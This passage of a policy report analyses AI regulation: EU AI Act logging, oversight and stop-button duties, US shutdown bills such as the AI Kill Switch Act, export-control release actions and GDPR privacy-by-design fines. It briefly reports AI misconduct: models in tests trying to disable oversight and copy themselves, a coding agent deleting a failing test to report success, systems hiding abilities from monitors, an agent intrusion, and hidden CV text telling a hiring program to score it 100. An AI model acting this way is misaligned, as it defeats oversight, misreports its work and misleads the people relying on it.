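| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | Choosing a measure of accuracy, and resisting hidden text in a CV that tells the program to give it 100 | Performance standard without a number |

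The final Article 10 is softer than the draft that Kretschmer and colleagues criticised. It requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". Providers can now comply, but it is much harder for an authority to show that a provider has failed to.

Article 15 sets no numerical limit comparable to the maximum head-injury score in the American crash test, and it is hard to think of one figure that would suit both a hiring tool and a surgical robot. Even for hiring alone, accuracy is difficult to define, because the employer learns how well the people it hired perform but not how well the rejected applicants would have done.

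### Automatic logs

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. This is a design mandate, because a provider that sold the ranking program without a logging function would break the rule even if every ranking were fair.

The Act leaves most of the log's contents unspecified. The system must record events relevant to three purposes: identifying when it may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

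A sensible engineer would have the ranking program record the time of each ranking, the software version, the job advertisement, a code for each application, its score, and any change a recruiter made. Anyone investigating a sudden shift in scores would need the version number to connect it to an update, and the employer would need the record of changes to tell whether recruiters ever disagree with the program.

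To check whether the program gives an ethnic minority lower scores, the provider may need data on ethnicity, a kind of sensitive data that European privacy law restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows providers to use such data to detect bias if other data are not enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The log may then lack information needed later to find out why the scores were biased.

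Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces on camera against a police database. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, all of which an inspector could check item by item.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years. An employer that recruits graduates once a year could delete last autumn's logs after six months, before it had this autumn's to compare them with. A regulator could reasonably argue that "appropriate" means longer in that case. The retention period also affects whether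 logs are still available as evidence in court.

Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, groups events under the purposes in Article 12. It also sets requirements for how to determine which events to log and for continually reassessing that choice. Outside biometrics, then, the law mandates a logging feature, but what the feature records depends at least partly on a management-based rule, which gives engineers a procedure for drawing up a list of events instead of the list itself.

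### Human oversight and the stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

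The stop button is the closest thing to a compulsory shutdown capability in the high-risk rules, but the provider has to enable it and the other oversight abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider has to build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible", and may instead specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The text sets no time limit for the halt, prescribes no test, and leaves "safe state" undefined, so the provider of the ranking program could argue that closing the window is enough.

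A safe state is easier to picture for a robot arm than for software that has already sent something out. If the ranking program only sorts a list, recruiters can stop it and go back to the unsorted list. But if it automatically emails a rejection to everyone who scores below 40, stopping it at noon does not undo the 300 rejections it has sent since nine o'clock. An engineer who took Article 14 seriously would hold the emails in a queue for a day so that a recruiter could cancel them. An AI agent halfway through changing a company's payroll records is even harder to stop safely, because an abrupt stop might leave the records in a worse state than letting it finish.

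The wording on automation bias is weaker, and a provider might satisfy it with a one-line warning to recruiters not to trust the scores too much. But if 2,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the power to override any score does little for a strong applicant in 900th place. Kretschmer and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they doubted that people could check so many outputs. An expert interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. A better design might add a few low-ranked applications to the recruiter's pile without showing their scores. Article 14 allows this but does not clearly require it.

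The standard may end up stricter than the law. The draft on human oversight, Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body, has clauses on how quickly people must react, what to do when nobody can intervene in real time, how to move to a safe state, and how to test for automation bias. If the final version keeps these clauses, a provider that wants the benefit of the standard will have to do more than print a warning.

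Biometrics is again the exception, because a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where the law considers it disproportionate. Overall, Article 14 is a performance standard ("effectively overseen") that contains a heavily qualified design mandate.

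### General-purpose models

The ranking program has a known purpose, so its provider can at least list the likely harms. This is much harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, because other companies can build the model into almost anything. The Act gives these developers a separate set of duties, and adds more for those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

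The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Using 20 trillion tokens would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The developer would then have to notify the Commission, but could argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of this group.

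Crossing the threshold is legal but triggers further duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties requires the model to have a specific feature.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) objects that lawmakers regulate by computing power and model size because these are easy to measure, although they are poor proxies for harms that depend on how people use a model. It argues that the resulting rules are broad in scope but shallow in substance. This objection would be more serious if the threshold were a ban, but a developer whose harmless model crosses it loses some time and money on testing. Dangerous models below the threshold are a bigger worry, because the Commission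 must notice the danger before it can designate them.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and developers that sign it write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how they will assess risks, which risks they will accept and what safeguards they will use. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment, under which a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

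This is almost purely a management-based rule. Unlike the American meat-plant rules, it sets no separate limit on results, and the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code is therefore only as strict as the framework each developer writes, which may be unavoidable while nobody can measure systemic risk well. Following the Code gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard because it creates no presumption of conformity.

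### What applies in December 2026

Most of the design duties described above do not apply yet. The omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the high-risk rules, and its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |
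| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

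The marking duty is a design mandate, similar to California's watermarking rule. The new ban is harder to classify. It covers systems made to produce such images, as well as general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as filtering training data and blocking certain prompts, and set the state of the art as the standard for assessing them. A court would ask much the same questions in a negligence case, but under the ban an authority can ask them before anyone is hurt.

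The delay can become permanent for older high-risk systems. If the company sells its first copy of the ranking program before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that version without ever meeting Articles 9 to 15, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to release early and put off improvements, although few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long. The omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate law on machinery.

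Standards are arriving slowly. The first deadline was April 2025, and a presentation published by the Council of the European Union shows that the Commission later moved it to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's quality management under Article 17, so it deals more with how the company works than with what the ranking program must contain. The logging draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the comment period on the oversight draft ended on October 7. The logging draft relies on a second logging standard, which iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists for planned publication in June 2027. Publication then would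 leave providers less than six months before the hiring rules apply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does not appear to have published a fine or a finding of non-compliance under the Act. Its power to fine model developers is only four months old. Investigations followed the agent intrusions of 2026, which a later section covers. The omnibus also put the Office in charge of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can demand access, inspect offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority would normally supervise the ranking program if it runs on another company's model.

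### Who decides what "appropriate" means

Because the Act leaves so much open, critics object that standards committees make the real decisions without answering to voters. How much unfairness to allow in a hiring tool is a political question as well as a technical one, and the oversight draft has a clause on limits to the risk that remains after safeguards. DIN sells that draft for at least €105.20. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards that pass the comment stage. The committee will instead deal with the comments in the next version, after the first is published, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how it reviews the standards, how transparent the process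 is and who can take part.

The Commission replies that it keeps control of the process because it decides which standards to request, sends observers to the committee's meetings, and reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect. Experts from industry, academia and civil society can join through their national standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC have set up a group to widen participation. Providers do not have to use the standards, and the Commission can write its own common specifications if the standards prove inadequate.

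The Commission's review gives the committees some supervision, but it is a weak check on the choices that matter most. The Commission can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but if the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, almost any level a committee picks will be compatible with it. Legislators could set the levels themselves, although their attempt to require error-free data suggests that they would sometimes do it badly. The people who know enough to write a workable standard often work for the companies that will have to follow it, so the EU gets their expertise and probably some of their employers' preferences.

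In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch would regulate less broadly, through narrow procedural safeguards such as good documentation and clear accountability. A duty to keep records leaves a committee fewer political choices than a duty to be "appropriately" accurate, but it also does less to stop a bad ranking program from reaching the market.

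## Shutdown duties and capability limits in American law and bills

The European AI Act requires a stop button only "as appropriate and proportionate". American legislators have drafted stricter shutdown duties for the most capable models. None has become law, and the closest attempt was California's in 2024.

### California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the finished model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer also had to write a safety protocol stating when it would carry out a full shutdown.

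The shutdown duty was a design mandate, but the bill combined it with a duty to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could sue for damages and fines. The largest fines, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, applied only if the violation had injured someone, harmed or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that left out the shutdown control and did no harm mainly risked a court order to add it. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first fine could not exceed $10 million, so damages were a far greater deterrent to a $500 million disaster.

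Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and so applied strict standards even to basic functions.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law, in force since January 2026, contains no shutdown duty. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Like the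 EU's Code of Practice, the law is a management-based rule that largely leaves the plan's content to the developer. Crossing the threshold leads mostly to paperwork, which may explain why in 2025 Newsom accepted a test much like the one in the vetoed bill.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill that revived the shutdown duty. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the bill's draft is dated July 13.

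The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The duties fall on companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to

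- stop inference, which is the computation that produces a model's answers;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or specify what it requires beyond stopping inference. It also sets no time limit, so the Secretary would have to decide whether an hour is fast enough. The department's voluntary technical standards are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rules they are supposed to help companies follow.

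The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), lists the ability to throttle a system (slow it down) as a requirement. The bill itself only tells the Secretary to consider requiring it, as part of a graduated set of measures that also includes disabling one capability, such as running code, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. These measures could matter more in practice than the full shutdown, because officials and companies will hesitate to use a control that cuts off every customer at once.

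The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Three others require no harm: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing don't count. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

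A company that receives an order must obey it as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and its activity data, and notify users where it can. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

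Penalties reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test and defies an order for 25 days would owe penalties equal to a year's revenue from the system. These penalties are large enough to deter nearly any company, unlike the EU's fines for high-risk systems. None of the money goes to victims, and the bill gives them no new right to sue.

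### What shutting down a model involves

Most people use a frontier model as a hosted service, with the weights on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can reject new requests, cancel those in progress and stop the programs that run the model. If several cloud companies host copies, the developer also needs their cooperation to shut them all down.

Shutting down a model does not necessarily stop actions that an AI agent has already set in motion. An agent works by sending repeated requests to a model and carrying out the replies. Suppose an agent has scheduled 400 payments for midnight and its developer shuts down the model at 10 p.m. The agent can make no further decisions, but the bank will still send the payments unless someone cancels them. A useful shutdown control would therefore also revoke agents' passwords and list their unfinished tasks. The bill does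 not explicitly require either, although suspending an account might achieve some of this.

Shutting down a hosted model creates a different problem when a critical service depends on it. If a hospital uses the model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and the developer cuts off access, pharmacists have to do every check themselves, perhaps with fewer staff than before the hospital bought the system. Switching to an earlier version would keep the service running, if that version does not have the same fault. The hospital can prepare better than the developer, by keeping a second system or practising manual checks, but the bill puts its duties on the company that operates the model.

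Downloadable weights are the hardest case because, once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that the government can then control the model only at certain chokepoints. SB 1047 therefore limited "full shutdown" to copies the developer controlled. The federal bill has a similar effect because its duties fall on whoever operates the model. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting another developer's published model could be covered, while a developer that only gave the weights away probably would not be. Neither the cloud company nor the developer could stop a copy running on a criminal's own machines.

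### Objections to a federal off switch

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the worry that an order would disrupt businesses that depend on a model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and by requiring any emergency order to be proportionate to the incident. But the emergency provisions do not separately require the Secretary to check what would stop working before issuing an order. Requiring the Secretary to consult the regulators of hospitals, banks and power grids first would help, with an exception for incidents where an hour's delay could lead to deaths.

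The danger of abuse is more serious, because the definition of loss of control is so broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Under a literal reading, that could be a covered incident, and an unfriendly Secretary could probably find a similar one at any large developer. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown over a deleted test, but the order might remain in force for weeks before a court said so. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. The Lieu–Moran bill names who may give the order but is much vaguer about when they may give it.

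Supporters can reply that the executive branch has already forced models offline without such a law (see the account of June 2026 below), and that a statute at least provides for a report to Congress and review by a named court. This is a good argument for having a statute, but it doesn't justify this definition. Congress could require a minimum level of harm, or evidence that serious harm is imminent, before the Secretary can order a full shutdown.

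A shutdown control could also attract attackers. Someone who stole the right credentials, or forged an order convincingly, could cut off millions of users, and a penalty of $20 million a day gives staff a reason to comply before checking. Hosted services already have this weakness, because anyone who runs the servers can turn them off, but the bill would add an official channel for orders from outside. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown and confirming each order through a separate channel would reduce the risk but delay the shutdown by a few minutes.

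Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the whole discussion is misdirected, arguing that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown and that policymakers should mandate monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Supporters of the bill point to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. If a model did copy itself elsewhere, a control on the developer's servers could not shut down the copy, so these tests support stopping a model early more than they support the switch itself.

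Gates's point about monitoring is the stronger half of the objection. A developer that hosts its own model already has most of the required controls, but they are useless until someone notices a problem. The bill does not require companies to look for covered incidents, and its reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of one, so companies that monitor less have a slight advantage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill that Giella also describes, comes closer to what Gates wants. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access.

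Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the Lieu–Moran bill, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, many developers would build that control without a mandate. The mandate would matter most where the people at risk are not customers and have no contract through which to demand the control.

### Which models a limit catches

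A capability limit restricts which capabilities a model may have, or who may use a model that has them. To identify the models covered, legislators have so far used training compute, cost, revenue and test results.

Developers know how much compute a model will use before training starts, but Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes compute as a way to screen models, not a definition of risk. A developer can plan a training run that stops just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and relatively cheap work after the main training run can add new ones. A model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations might therefore be more dangerous than one trained a year earlier with slightly more.

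As computing gets cheaper, a cost threshold lets developers use more of it before the rule applies. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rent halves, it buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and a developer can train a model with twice as much computation without reaching the threshold. A threshold set as a fixed number of operations gets cheaper to cross every year, so the rule comes to cover smaller companies. SB 1047 used both tests and fixed the price at the start of training. The Kill Switch Act refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date, so a model might drop out of coverage as computing gets cheaper.

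Its revenue test has a larger gap. The $500 million must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each new model counts as a separate technology, a model released in March earned nothing the year before, so no company has to be able to shut it down until at least the following January. The Secretary could close this gap through the annual updates to the definitions that the bill calls for. Even then, the test would exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. Schmitz's analysis suggests regulating such companies first, because they could not pay for a disaster.

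The bill also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. SB 1047 would have covered them because its shutdown duty began before training.

Tests of ability are meant to measure the danger itself, but they can also miss dangerous models. A test for hacking skill does not detect a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that does badly in a test may do much better when a user gives it more time or better software. Developers can train a model to score just below the limit on a public test, while a secret one may leave them unsure which rules apply until they have paid for training. Tech Policy Press recommends combining a threshold with tests for dangerous abilities, checks after significant changes, attention to how widely a model spreads, and incident reports. This would catch more dangerous models but leave more to officials' judgement, and the events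 of 2026 show why it matters what form that judgement takes.

### Release controls without a new law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help the government select those partners. The order does not limit models' abilities and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

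Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It launched the model broadly after the administration approved the launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these two events turned a voluntary programme into de facto licensing, because developers could no longer treat a request as optional. The inference is reasonable, although it rests on only one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch.

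The conditions of this informal licence are not public. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Writing in October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers or who may see it. A developer can't design a model to meet a limit it has never read, so the secrecy removes much of the advantage that rules made in advance have over lawsuits.

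The legal basis is weak as well. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. An essay from the Harvard Law Review objects that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. In May 2025, the bureau rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order more broadly, for relying on wide executive discretion and trying to avoid the usual rulemaking and accountability.

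Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary. The government apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, rather than on an agreed test or threshold. Because the action came after release, it also disrupted customers, as critics fear a kill switch would. Lieu's office cites the same episode in support of its bill, because the Commerce Department had to rely on a law written for another purpose.

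Critics draw opposite conclusions from the risk of political abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The James Madison Institute expects any compulsory checkpoint to become a political tool, even if that was not the intent. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted since 2024. Voluntary testing limits the government's power only while officials accept a refusal, and the events of June 2026 suggest they may not.

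### Compulsory testing and the state of the bills

PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal planned a federal programme to evaluate AI risks. Congress has had their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, since September 2025. It would place the programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part. Penalties would start at $1 million a day. The bill would require developers to undergo testing and hand over information, but it is not itself a capability limit because it sets no score that a model must reach.

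A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would thus combine government control over model releases with the language of negligence law in one statute.

Developers have asked for some of this regulation themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory testing and auditing that July. But OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 when it was close to passing in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. In 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a proposal by Amodei. Such access could produce better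 evidence than a short government test, but a company can withdraw it when a launch is late. A legal duty would also bind competitors that promise nothing, so a careful company has good reason to want one. A rich company might also want one if its smaller rivals can't afford the tests.

| Measure | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Full shutdown capability and reasonable care | Vetoed in September 2024 |
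| SB 53 (California) | Published safety plan and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and obedience to emergency orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Shutdown control operated by the developer | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before deployment | Not passed |
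| FRONTIER Act | Risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House; sponsors disagree with critics over state law |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; voluntary access before release | In effect, with the framework unpublished |

Senator John Kennedy's Emergency Button Act failed on a procedural request that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy would let the company control the switch, which avoids the danger of a political shutdown but relies on the company to stop its own source of income.

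Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers by then and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, but Trump threatened before the election to veto their legislation. The FRONTIER Act could weaken California's law. As introduced, it would bar states from adding substantive duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but no bill text had followed as of late November.

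## Privacy by design as a precedent

European privacy law has included a general duty to design for privacy since May 2018. This provides several years of evidence on how companies respond when a law requires them to build protection into a product but mostly leaves the method to them.

Privacy by design began in Canada in the 1990s with Ann Cavoukian, later the privacy commissioner of Ontario. In *The 7 Foundational Principles*, Cavoukian asks organisations to prevent privacy failures instead of repairing them, to make privacy the default setting and to build it in from the start. She also asks for security throughout the data's life, openness, and respect for users. The remaining principle, that privacy need not reduce functionality, is more a hope than a rule, because a tool for finding friends cannot work if it blocks all searches for people.

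Privacy regulators from many countries endorsed the principles in a 2010 resolution. As Cavoukian recounts in *Privacy by Design*, they invited one another to promote the principles in national law, and the US Federal Trade Commission recommended the approach to companies in 2012. The EU then made a version of it compulsory in Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### What Article 25 requires

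The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Paragraph 1 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the law's principles into practice, such as collecting no more data than necessary. In choosing them, the controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of what it does with the data, and the risk to people. The only measure the paragraph names is pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), which it gives as an example.

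Under paragraph 2, which covers defaults, a controller may use only the data it needs for each purpose unless the user chooses otherwise. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. One much more specific sentence bars the system from opening a person's data to an indefinite number of people unless that person does something to allow it.

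That sentence is close to a design mandate because it requires a particular limit to be built into the product. Paragraph 1 is too broad to be one, because it sets a goal without a numerical target, and staff training can count towards meeting it.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25* (2020), written jointly by the EU's national privacy regulators, limit the excuses controllers can give for not complying. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures but can't cite cost as a reason for having none. A measure that was adequate when the product launched may become inadequate as technology improves. The duty applies to controllers of every size, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB publishes guidelines on data protection by design and by default* notes.

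If a 14-year-old joins a video-sharing app and the account is public by default, strangers can watch the child's videos without the child having chosen to let them, which breaks paragraph 2. The app must make the account private at first but may let the child make it public later. A programmer can build that in an afternoon, and a regulator can check it by signing up. Paragraph 1 raises harder questions, such as whether strangers should be able to message a private account or see its list of followers, how strongly the app should warn a child who wants to go public, and whether a 17-year-old needs the same warning. The answers depend on risk and context, and careful engineers could disagree about all of them.

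### Fines for bad design

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American and Chinese platforms, because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In November 2022 it fined Meta €265 million for breaching both paragraphs of Article 25. Facebook and Instagram had tools that let people find friends by uploading phone numbers from their address books. Scrapers, who copy data in bulk with automated programs, uploaded huge lists of numbers and matched them to profiles, and details of about 533 million people later appeared online. The scrapers didn't need to break into anything, because the tools worked as Meta had designed them. A default that kept phone numbers unsearchable would have made the scraping much harder.

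The commission's case against TikTok is almost identical to the example of the 14-year-old. According to Matheson's *DPC fines TikTok €345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data*, the commission found that in the last five months of 2020, TikTok made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, so anyone could see their posts, even without a TikTok account. At sign-up, children could press "Go Private" or "Skip", which left the account public. Two other national regulators objected to the Irish draft decision, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Watchdog hands TikTok fine of €345 million* (2023), and the European Data Protection Board had to settle the dispute.

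The €345 million headline figure overstates the penalty for the design. IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data* reports that €180 million of it was for unclear information, such as telling children that "everyone" could see an account without explaining whether that meant all TikTok users or the whole internet. TikTok appealed the fine to the EU's General Court and challenged the accompanying compliance order in Ireland, The Irish Times reported in *TikTok fights back over €345m DPC privacy fine* (2023).

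TikTok made the accounts of under-16s private by default in January 2021, more than two and a half years before the fine. Fear of a fine may have contributed to the change, but the fine itself can't have caused it.

In a newer case, which took even longer, the commission fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 over a breach in September 2018. Of that, €240 million was under Article 25. A flaw in a feature that showed users how their profile looked to others gave attackers the digital keys to about 29 million accounts. Both Meta cases followed a leak. Although Article 25 applies before any harm occurs, the regulator often started investigating afterwards.

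### What a person must show to get compensation

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation from a controller whose breach harms them, and the harm can be emotional. The EU Court of Justice set out the conditions in May 2023, in a case about Austria's postal service, which had used statistics to guess people's political leanings. One person was upset by the guess about him and claimed €1,000. The court held that a claimant must show a breach of the regulation, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage may be slight.

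In two rulings that December, the court made claims somewhat easier. A well-founded fear that criminals will misuse leaked data can count as damage. The law also presumes that the controller was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Article 82 is therefore more favorable to claimants than ordinary negligence, but it does not impose strict liability.

The scraping of Facebook led to claims of this kind as well as the fine. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of one's data is itself damage, and suggested about €100 as suitable compensation. It also thought that Facebook's default, which let anyone search for a user by phone number, had probably broken the rule against using more data than necessary. At €100 each, 2.65 million people would have to win before the damages equalled the Irish fine. Few people will go to court for €100 unless somebody organises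 the claims for them, and a low chance of suit is one of Shavell's reasons for preferring regulation. The German court and the Irish regulator largely agreed about the design, so the damages and the fine at least pushed Meta in the same direction.

### Paper compliance and vague drafting

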